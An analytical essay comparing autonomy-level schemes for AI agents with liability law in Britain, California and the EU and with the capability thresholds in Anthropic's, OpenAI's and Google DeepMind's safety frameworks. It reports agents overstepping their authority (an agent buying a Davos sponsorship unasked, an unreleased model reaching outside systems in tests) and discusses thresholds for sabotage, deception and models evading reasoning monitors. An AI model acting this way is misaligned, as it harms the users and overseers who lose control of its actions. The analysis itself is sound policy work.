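Interface treats British law as proof that a legislature can attach liability to levels, but the statutes do not support its description of them. It says that both the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which covers compensation, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers criminal liability, use a classification based on levels of autonomy.

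The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a single self-driving test. A vehicle passes if its makers designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that no individual is controlling the vehicle or watching the road in order to step in immediately. The government assesses vehicles for particular locations and circumstances, so the same car may pass on a motorway and fail in a city centre. The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle that passes and meets the other requirements.

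Authorisation then determines who is responsible for the driving. For each feature, it must specify whether the car needs a "user-in-charge", a person who can take control, or can travel without one. It must also name an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard of the test. While an authorised feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives.

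Under the Act, the user-in-charge is the person who gets the immunity. Interface's brief instead states that users are liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, and by analogy keeps liability with the users of level 1 to 3 agents. The brief describes the immunity correctly elsewhere, but its analogy for the lower levels depends on this misreading of "in charge".

The immunity does not cover tampering, offences unrelated to the driving itself, or anything that happens after the car has asked the person to take over and the time for doing so has run out, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The request must be perceptible and leave enough time to respond, and the car must deal safely with a person who fails to respond. These requirements may be the part of the Act most useful for AI agents. An agent that asks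 a sleeping user to approve a payment within thirty seconds, for example, has not meaningfully handed back control.

A car's SAE level does not decide who is liable for its driving. If the government authorises only one of two cars with the same design and SAE level, the person in the driving seat of that car is immune from prosecution for its driving, but the person in the other car is not. The government could also authorise both a level 3 feature and a level 4 feature for use with a user-in-charge, and the two users would have the same protection.

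The levels are still a rough guide, because a level 2 car needs a driver to supervise it and so cannot pass the test. The Act's one important dividing line is therefore near the boundary between SAE levels 2 and 3. Interface's main text places the shift in liability one level higher, but the two scales measure different things, so their numbers need not match.

The Act also gives less support than Interface suggests for moving liability to developers. According to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the authorised company would face regulatory sanctions if something went wrong, which differ from the driver's criminal liability. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator who is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. So at the highest degree of autonomy, whoever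 runs the service bears an important share of the responsibility. The closest equivalent for refund agents is the retailer, which Interface's scheme would classify as a user and relieve of liability.

Under the 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim directly, and, as the Scottish Law Commission explains, the victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This scheme also depends on a single condition, that the car was driving itself, meaning that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it. A similar scheme could be useful for AI agents without any scale of autonomy.

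Nobody yet knows how well the 2024 Act works. In May 2026 the official text still marked the Act's authorisation scheme as not yet in force, and the Secretary of State cannot authorise anything until a statement of safety principles takes effect. PACTS, a transport safety body, held a roundtable on that statement in July 2026. Interface acknowledges that there is little evidence about the Act's effects on drivers, companies or victims.

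### Users who choose the most autonomous agent

If less control always meant less liability, users could protect themselves by giving up control. A retailer that paid a clerk to check refunds would be liable for the clerk's mistakes, while a competitor that replaced its clerks with a level 5 agent would save their wages and pass the cost of errors to the developer. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risks because somebody else bears the cost.

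Interface raises this problem itself and argues that neither users nor developers should be "fully off the hook". Users would keep a duty to take care when deciding whether to deploy an agent, choosing which one to use, and overseeing it. That duty matters more for AI agents than for cars because no government authorises agents before they go on sale, so users can't rely on an official assurance of safety. Developers would have to explain what their agents can do, build in opportunities for oversight, and add safeguards for when oversight fails.

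This is a sensible answer, but it makes liability depend much less on the level. To decide whether the retailer was careless in deploying a level 5 agent, a court would have to know how reliable the agent was, how much money it could send, whether the retailer had set a cap and whether anyone could recover a mistaken payment. Two level 5 agents could differ on all of these. The court can still use the level to work out where to look for carelessness. If the agent needs approval for each payment, the court can examine how the clerk handled the approvals, but if it never asks for approval, the court has to examine the decision to deploy it and the limits on what it could do.

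Interface hopes that stricter standards for level 5 would lead developers to offer level 3 or 4 agents with real control points, such as approval for financial transactions. But developers might also add approval requests mainly to keep liability with the user. If a clerk has to approve four hundred refunds an hour, the developer can blame the clerk for errors, but the retailer gets little protection. Interface partly addresses this by asking developers to take account of research on how people interact with computers. A court would still have to judge whether the clerk had a realistic chance to catch the error, and a level that records only whether there is an approval step would not help with that.

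A court would also have to establish the agent's level. Interface concedes that measuring autonomy is an open research problem, because autonomy depends on tools, restrictions and how people use the agent, as well as on the model. The relevant level in a lawsuit would be the one at the time of the harm, but users of coding agents can change how often they have to approve actions mid-session. Without a reliable log, the two sides might argue about the level as much as about the negligence.

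### Autonomy as a defence

California has legislated against the most extreme version of the idea that autonomy relieves people of liability. Under Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026.

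The statute mentions levels only in its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The same rule applies at every level, so a retailer is barred from blaming its agent whether the agent is level 2 or level 5.

But Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the American firm Jones Walker, point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the law is narrow. It does not make anyone strictly liable, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and how far others were at fault. So users of a level 5 agent cannot defend themselves by saying that it acted on its own, but they can argue that the developer hid a defect that no careful user would have found. Interface's proposal is compatible with this as long as courts treat the level as evidence about whether the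 defendant took enough care, and not as an excuse.

The two rulings that Lee and colleagues discuss both concern chatbots, not agents. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case about a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida allowed several claims to go ahead but did not decide who was liable. It considered the product's design, whether the harm was foreseeable and what each defendant had done. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal refused to let the airline blame its chatbot for wrong information as if the chatbot were a separate party. Neither ruling relied on an autonomy level, and neither shows how a court would treat an agent that spends money or deletes files.

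Lee and colleagues advise companies preparing for such a case to show how they limited the agent's authority, which controls they had in place and whether the conduct was foreseeable, rather than point to the machine's autonomy. Approval steps, access controls, test records and logs would all help. A company's oversight and containment measures may therefore affect its liability more directly than the agent's autonomy level does.

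### Defective products

Product liability gives victims another way to claim against the developer, and it does not require them to show that the developer was careless. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new rules are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They make clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. A court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the victim shows that this is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

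None of this depends on a level of autonomy, since a writing assistant and an unattended agent can both be defective. Control does matter under the Directive, but in a different sense from Interface's. A manufacturer can remain responsible for a defect that arises after the sale if it comes from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. This test concerns the developer's continuing power over the product, not how closely the user supervises it. The developer's liability for two level 4 agents could therefore differ if one runs on the developer's servers and changes every week while the other stays unchanged on a customer's computer.

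The Directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes. A family could therefore have a claim if an agent wiped its photographs, but generally not if the agent only wasted its money, because the Directive does not cover purely financial loss.

### Delegation and authority

Agency law determines when one person, the principal, has to answer for what another person, the agent, does on the principal's behalf. An employee told to buy a van has actual authority to do so. If the employer has let a dealer believe that the employee may also buy lorries, the employer may be bound by a lorry purchase too, because the employee had apparent authority.

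Whether principal-agent rules carry over to AI is unsettled, and *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) lists their use among the points that lawyers are likely to dispute. An AI agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or hold it to a promise. *Machines Without Principals* describes sophisticated machines as agents or instruments of people and companies that can be held to account. Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, likewise see the AI as a means of attributing conduct to someone else. Autonomy is only one of five factors they would consider in deciding whether to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. The others are its persistence toward a goal, how far it invites reliance, its opacity and the setting in which it operates.

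Interface's view has some support in agency law. Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs, partly because they do not control how the contractor works. This resembles the claim that less control should mean less liability. But a victim can sue a contractor and not a piece of software, which counts against Interface's view.

With contracts, however, a principal who gives an agent wider authority is bound by more of what the agent does. If the retailer tells a purchasing manager to "buy whatever we need", it will find it harder to disown an order than if it had named a product and a price. On Interface's scale, a broad instruction to an AI system suggests a higher level, and so *less* liability for the user. The two differ because agency law also protects the outsider who relied on the deal, whereas the proposal concentrates on dividing blame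 between user and developer.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) instead proposes basing liability on what the user authorised. When a person uses AI as a mere tool, Yao applies the ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings. When the two plan together, Yao turns to the rules on contractors and professional advice. The third case is "autonomous drift", in which the agent changes its aims or takes new steps without checking with the user. Yao compares this to an employee leaving their work to pursue their own ends, for which an employer is often not liable. Drift may also call for strict product liability.

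One of Yao's examples is an unauthorised commitment that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to write to people, but not to buy a sponsorship. The agent did both unsupervised on the same night, so its autonomy level cannot explain why a court might treat the emails and the sponsorship differently.

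For this reason, Yao applies the categories to stages of an interaction, and would have courts use the agent's log to find where it departed from its assigned task. This is harder when the limits of the task are unclear. An instruction to arrange access to Davos might cover a modest fee, for example, and Yao accepts that the usual language about the scope of authority can support either side. Still, judges have long experience with that kind of argument and none with deciding whether an agent was at level 3 or level 4.

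### A wrong purchase at three levels

Suppose the online retailer uses an agent to buy stock. The retailer needs 200 kettles at €20 each, but the agent mistakenly orders 2,000. The order costs €40,000 instead of €4,000, and the supplier refuses to take any kettles back.

At level 2, an employee chooses the kettle and the supplier. The agent enters the wrong quantity on the order form, and the employee submits it. At level 4, the agent notices that stock is low and chooses the supplier. The employee approves a summary that gives the price per kettle but omits the quantity. At level 5, the agent places the order alone, and the employee finds out when the kettles arrive.

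The supplier wants its €40,000, and the retailer wants the developer to cover the unwanted €36,000. Interface's proposal mainly concerns the second dispute. The table assumes ordinary contract and agency principles, which vary between countries.

| Level | Under the proposal | Supplier against retailer today | Retailer against developer today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The retailer bears the loss, since its employee could have read the form | The retailer has to pay | Weak claim, unless the software concealed the quantity |
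| 4 | Liability moves toward the developer, though the employee's approval still counts | The retailer has to pay | Better claim, because the summary left out the quantity |
| 5 | The developer bears most of the loss, less a share for careless deployment | The retailer probably has to pay, as the order came from its account | Depends on the defect, the warnings and the contract |

The supplier probably wins at all three levels. It received an order from the retailer's own account and had no reason to care how much software was involved. The retailer's best chance would be to show that the supplier must have realised the order was a mistake, for instance because the retailer had never bought more than 200 kettles at a time. That argument is equally strong at level 2 and level 5.

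The strength of the retailer's claim against the developer does vary with the level, because it is easier to blame an employee who had the correct information than one who never saw the order. But the claim at level 4 depends almost entirely on the summary having left out the quantity. If the summary had shown "2,000 kettles, €40,000" in large type, the claim would be nearly as weak as at level 2, even though the agent would still be at level 4.

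Tort law may not help the retailer much. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases, and the EU's product liability rules exclude it, so the retailer's contract with the developer would probably matter most. If that contract limits damages to a month's subscription fee, the retailer may recover very little at any autonomy level. In California, the developer could not argue in its defence that the agent acted autonomously, but it could point out that the retailer had given a stock-buying agent an unlimited company card. A €5,000 limit on the card would have blocked the order at levels 2, 4 and 5.

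## The view that safeguards should follow what a model can do alone

Schemes based on the user's role or on liability apply to agents that somebody has already configured. When an AI laboratory finishes training a model, nobody has yet chosen the model's tools or decided who will approve its actions, but the laboratory must already protect the model from theft and decide whether to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore tie their safeguards mainly to capability, especially to what a model can do without help. People in this field often use "autonomy" to mean that ability. Lassiter and Bent, for instance, define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance.

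The laboratories also use levels to describe how far AI has come, which is a different job from choosing safeguards.

### Levels that describe progress

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage scale. Stage 1 is chatbots, and stage 2 is "reasoners", which solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate. Stage 3 is agents, which can spend days acting on a user's behalf. Stage 4 systems help to invent things, and a stage 5 system can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI's executives put the company at stage 1 and close to stage 2.

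OpenAI attached no safeguards to its stages. The boundary between stages 2 and 3 could matter for control, since a system that starts to act needs credentials that someone can restrict. The later boundaries concern the kind of work a system does, and an inventive system may work under constant supervision. Stage 3 covers the online retailer's refund agent whether it can pay out €100 or €10,000.

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates capability and autonomy separately. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The paper rates a system's performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled adult) to "superhuman", and notes whether it performs at that level in one field or many. The autonomy scale has six levels, each with examples of the risks it brings.

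| Level | Division of work | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | People do everything | Existing risks only |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person calls on it | Excessive trust, manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Treating the AI as human, rapid social change |
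| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance | Mass unemployment |
| 5. Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the user. Morris and colleagues argue that better performance makes higher autonomy possible but not always desirable, so a designer may choose a lower level of autonomy than the system could handle.

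The paper names risks but does not specify how to address them. An approval step or a sandbox would do little about mass unemployment. Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, is the only risk that clearly calls for such measures, and it is introduced at the top boundary. That boundary plausibly matters for decisions, for the same reason as the boundary between a user who approves actions and one who only observes.

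### Anthropic's thresholds

Thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

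Two of the thresholds concern autonomous action or automated research. The threshold for *misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings* applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals autonomously and deceive people. It must also be plausible that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, such sabotage is most likely at an AI company, where a model could interfere with its successor's training or with evidence about safety.

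Once models cross this threshold, Anthropic describes their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in a public Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. As the risk grows, that argument would probably have to rest on measures such as code review, monitoring and internal restrictions on what the models can access.

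Either substitution or acceleration can meet the threshold for *automated R&D*. Substitution means that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research.

Doubling the rate here means fitting two normal years of growth into one. If a normal year multiplies effective scale (computing power times the efficiency of algorithms) by *G*, a year at double the rate multiplies it by *G*². In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so *G* is 9 and a year at double the rate multiplies effective scale by 81, not 18. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest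 pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans five measures:

- research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- full logs of critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models
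- systematic tests of its models' tendencies, including examination of their internal mechanisms
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding them
- Risk Reports on this work, reviewed by at least one outside expert

Anthropic commits to delaying a model only in scenarios that depend on its competitors. For example, if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model past this threshold, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Its industry-wide recommendation includes security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. That level should withstand most operations by the leading state hacking groups. Anthropic also recommends controls that even a company's chief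 executive could not easily get around.

The policy has one more trigger, which depends on how Anthropic uses a model. If the company deploys an unreleased model internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", the next Risk Report has to cover it.

### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

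A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then strengthen its security against theft. The Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the company for not working out its response to Critical capabilities in advance.

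The cybersecurity thresholds also concern what a model can do alone. The High threshold covers models that automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It triggers security controls and, for models that OpenAI releases, safeguards against misuse. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, all "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

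The threshold was one reason for stricter controls. Another was that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In response, OpenAI tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed models against the High threshold for self-improvement and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

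### Google DeepMind's thresholds

The thresholds in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are called "critical capability levels", and the September 2025 version has two for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

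The framework recommends security at about RAND level 3 for acceleration and about level 4 for automation. Level 3 is enough to resist organised criminals and many insiders. In either case, Google DeepMind also reviews a safety case before an external launch or large-scale internal use.

A separate, more exploratory part of the framework covers models that could undermine human control. Once a model is good enough at understanding its situation and acting stealthily that Google DeepMind cannot rule this out, the framework proposes using an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. It has no settled answer for models that could evade such a monitor.

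### What the laboratories dropped or weakened

All three laboratories once had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to acquire resources, copy itself and keep itself running without people. This ability is the closest to what most people would call an autonomous AI, but by April 2025 none of the three used it to trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned its threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024, which led only to more testing and faster preparation. The company said that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require its next tier of protections. Google DeepMind removed its own threshold in February 2025. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy" as a category, and the 2025 version moved replication to a list of research topics, as The Decoder describes.

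Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold for research. In March 2025 it had split its AI research threshold in two, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic suggests in it that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible. The threshold for high-stakes misalignment partly replaces the entry-level one, which also required an account of misalignment risks.

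The consequences of reaching a threshold changed as well. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such measures. Anthropic dropped this commitment on the grounds that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Both reasons may be good, but a threshold now has much less force than it had in 2024.

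The July 2026 version also narrowed the definition of acceleration. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI researchers brought it back to the old pace. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but this would not meet the threshold, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of a process that keeps speeding up. Two companies could have identical models that do the same research with equally little supervision, and only one might cross the threshold because it also bought more computers.

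### Crossing a threshold in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the automated R&D threshold. The next day, it disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the filing concerned where the company's research was heading.

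This is a rare chance to see which measures change when a company crosses a threshold it set for itself. Some measures were already under way, as Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met its internal testing goal on 6 October, at least for the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The filing's only commitments were further reports and an evaluation of the implications.

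Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. This requirement should have taken effect when the company as a whole crossed the automated R&D threshold, but it may not apply yet. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses that threshold, and Anthropic made its decision about models that do not exist yet. If no current model meets the definition, outside review may still be optional.

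METR, an outside reviewer, had already found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's unpublished figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

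A factor of 1.97 is so close to 2 that reasonable people could put the company on either side. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so outsiders can do little to settle the matter.

### Why laboratories start from capability

The best argument for this approach is that some safeguards take months or years to build, so a laboratory has to start before it knows how anyone will deploy the model. OpenAI says it published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the thresholds, so that it could plan its response. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to act on an expected acceleration, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it has already happened.

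Permissions are also easy for other people to change. A retailer can turn off an approval step that the developer recommended, and a customer can give an agent a new tool. A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can ignore every restriction in the original product. Security against theft therefore has to match what the model could do without those restrictions. The autonomy level of the authorised product would not help to decide how strong that security should be.

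This argument works best for security and for tests before release, and is much less useful for judging a particular deployment. A model that exceeds every capability threshold may be fairly safe if it can only read public documents, while a much weaker model could lose a retailer thousands of euros if its payment password has no spending limit. The laboratories' frameworks are meant for catastrophes and would not cover the second case.

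### One approval away

Feng and colleagues object to thresholds that depend on whether an agent can complete a task alone. One of their examples is an agent that generates its own revenue. Suppose a level 5 agent can do this unaided, while a level 4 agent needs its user to approve one step. A pass/fail test would flag only the level 5 agent, even though the level 4 agent poses similar risks if a simple approval lets it earn the same money. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to examine how much help an agent needs, as well as whether it succeeds alone.

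The objection is right that testing an agent without people has a weakness. An agent that opens online shops might stop whenever a payment company asks a person to confirm their identity. A criminal using the agent could do that in a minute, so its failure in the test would be weak evidence that it is safe.

A laboratory could reply that a competent capability test removes such steps. If the level 4 agent stops only because its software asks for permission, testers can turn off the request, and the model will then pass just as the level 5 agent does. The objection applies only when the agent really needs something from a person.

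Even then, the amount of help matters because people's time is limited. If each agent needs one minute of help per hour, one person can keep 60 agents running, and 10,000 agents need about 167 people working at once. That would stop most lone criminals but not a government or a large company. If each agent needs half an hour of expert help per hour, the same operation takes 5,000 experts. Complete independence matters most to people who have few helpers, so a threshold set at that point is reasonable when the main worry is a lone criminal or a model that has escaped its owners. It comes too late against a well-staffed attacker, who can use agents that still need help.

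The newer thresholds partly avoid the problem. Anthropic's current policy has no revenue threshold. The policy's acceleration test measures how fast AI is improving, whether or not researchers approve each experiment. A model that does 95% of the research and needs people for the rest would not meet the substitution test but could still meet the acceleration test. In its High threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI assumes that researchers are working with the model.

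Feng and colleagues' objection still applies to Google DeepMind's automation level, which requires a model to do all of a team's work. It may also apply to the Critical level for cybersecurity, because the 2025 framework describes exploits developed "without human intervention", which would exclude an agent that needs a single approval. OpenAI describes Astra as working without a person guiding each step. This looser standard seems more useful, because a dangerous model that needed occasional approvals would still meet it.

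### Which thresholds pass the test

The decision-relevance test needs a small change here, because these thresholds apply to models and companies before anyone builds an agent. The table shows what each threshold measures and what happens when it is crossed.

| Threshold | What it triggers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five stages | Nothing | Capability |
| Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels | Nothing specified | Division of work between people and AI |
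| Anthropic: high-stakes misalignment | Public reporting on risk and monitoring | Capability, reach and reliance |
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Security research, logging, alignment tests, outside review | Capability, or the pace of progress |
| Anthropic: large-scale, fully autonomous research | Inclusion in the next Risk Report | Autonomy in use |
| OpenAI: High self-improvement | Stronger security | Usefulness to researchers |
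| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | A halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Capability, or the pace of progress |
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Safeguards during development | Capability with little or no help |
| Google DeepMind: research acceleration | Security level 3 and a safety case | Effect on the pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind: research automation | Security level 4 and a safety case | Capability without help |

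Every threshold in the three safety frameworks passes on paper, since each has at least one measure attached. The boundary between Google DeepMind's two research levels is especially clear because crossing it raises the recommended security level by one. Anthropic's automated R&D threshold is weaker in practice than in the policy, since several of its measures began earlier and its effect on outside review is unclear. None of the thresholds determines who is liable for harm.

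Most of these thresholds measure capability, even where the documents use the word "autonomy". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists high-stakes misalignment under "Autonomy threat model 1", but that threshold also depends on how much access a system has and how heavily people rely on it, so it is better suited to choosing controls than a test of independence alone would be. If Anthropic removed a model's access to sensitive systems, the model could fall below the threshold without becoming any less capable.

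Only the trigger for fully autonomous research depends on autonomy in the strict sense. Suppose one copy of an unreleased model runs experiments that researchers approve, while another copy of the same model runs thousands with nobody involved. Under the policy, only the unsupervised copy is guaranteed to be covered in the next Risk Report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also measures how much research AI performs separately from how well people oversee its agents. But a Risk Report can appear months after the research starts, and the policy does not require anyone to approve the experiments or limit what the unsupervised copy can access.

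## The view that one scale is not enough

Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes misalignment combines a model's abilities, its access, and how heavily people rely on it. Some researchers want to rate properties like these separately for every AI agent. They argue that a single autonomy level hides differences, especially in reach, that should change how people control an agent.

### Earlier ways of splitting the scale

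Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale gives a whole system one number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split it up by function in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, to give engineers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. They distinguished between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and engineers can automate each to a different degree. For example, the online retailer's refund agent could read complaints and check them against the policy on its own, while a clerk sets the amount and makes the payment. A single number would misdescribe the agent's role in either reading complaints or paying refunds.

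In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues split up a different concept, "agenticness". They treated it as a matter of degree because they saw no clear line between agents and other AI systems. It has four components: how complex a system's goals are, how complex the environments are in which it can succeed, how well it adapts to surprises, and how reliably it works with little supervision. These are mostly forms of capability. For example, a program that plays every board game expertly scores higher on environmental complexity than one that plays only chess, though neither is dangerous.

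Shavit and colleagues attached approval steps to actions, such as large, irreversible payments, rather than to scores on these components. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, but it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Requiring approval for large purchases would have prevented this no matter how agentic the assistant was.

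Agenticness matters more for containment. Shavit and colleagues warn that fixed prohibitions may become less effective as agents improve, because an agent that cannot do something itself could persuade a person by email to do it. They recommend network controls that let agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels.

### Four dimensions

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and identified four properties to rate, each from 0 to 5. *Nature* published a later version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, on 12 August 2026.

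*Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. The scale is adapted from the carmakers' levels. The "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group but sometimes another AI system.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 Restricted | Performs a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
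| A.2 Partial | Performs a range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
| A.5 Full | Performs all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

*Efficacy* is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, and is close to reach.

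*Goal complexity* runs from pursuing one simple goal directly (GC.1) to balancing many difficult subgoals (GC.4) and generating new goals without limit (GC.5). Turning off a light is a simple goal, and choosing the right interest rate for a country is complex. One possible measure is the length of the tasks an agent can complete, judged by the effort they take people.

*Generality* runs from one narrow task (G.1) to everything people can do with their minds (G.5). An agent can have complex goals but little generality, or the reverse. A system managing the world's air traffic would have complex goals in a single field, while a simple household assistant might help with many unrelated chores, according to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *Nature* article.

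Goal complexity and generality are both forms of capability, and none of the four dimensions records permission.

### The efficacy matrix

Efficacy depends on how much control an agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is. An agent may only observe, have a limited effect that is usually local and temporary, cause substantial and lasting change, or have nearly full control.

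The environment can be simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical environment, the agent handles objects itself.

| Environment | No impact (only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
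|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

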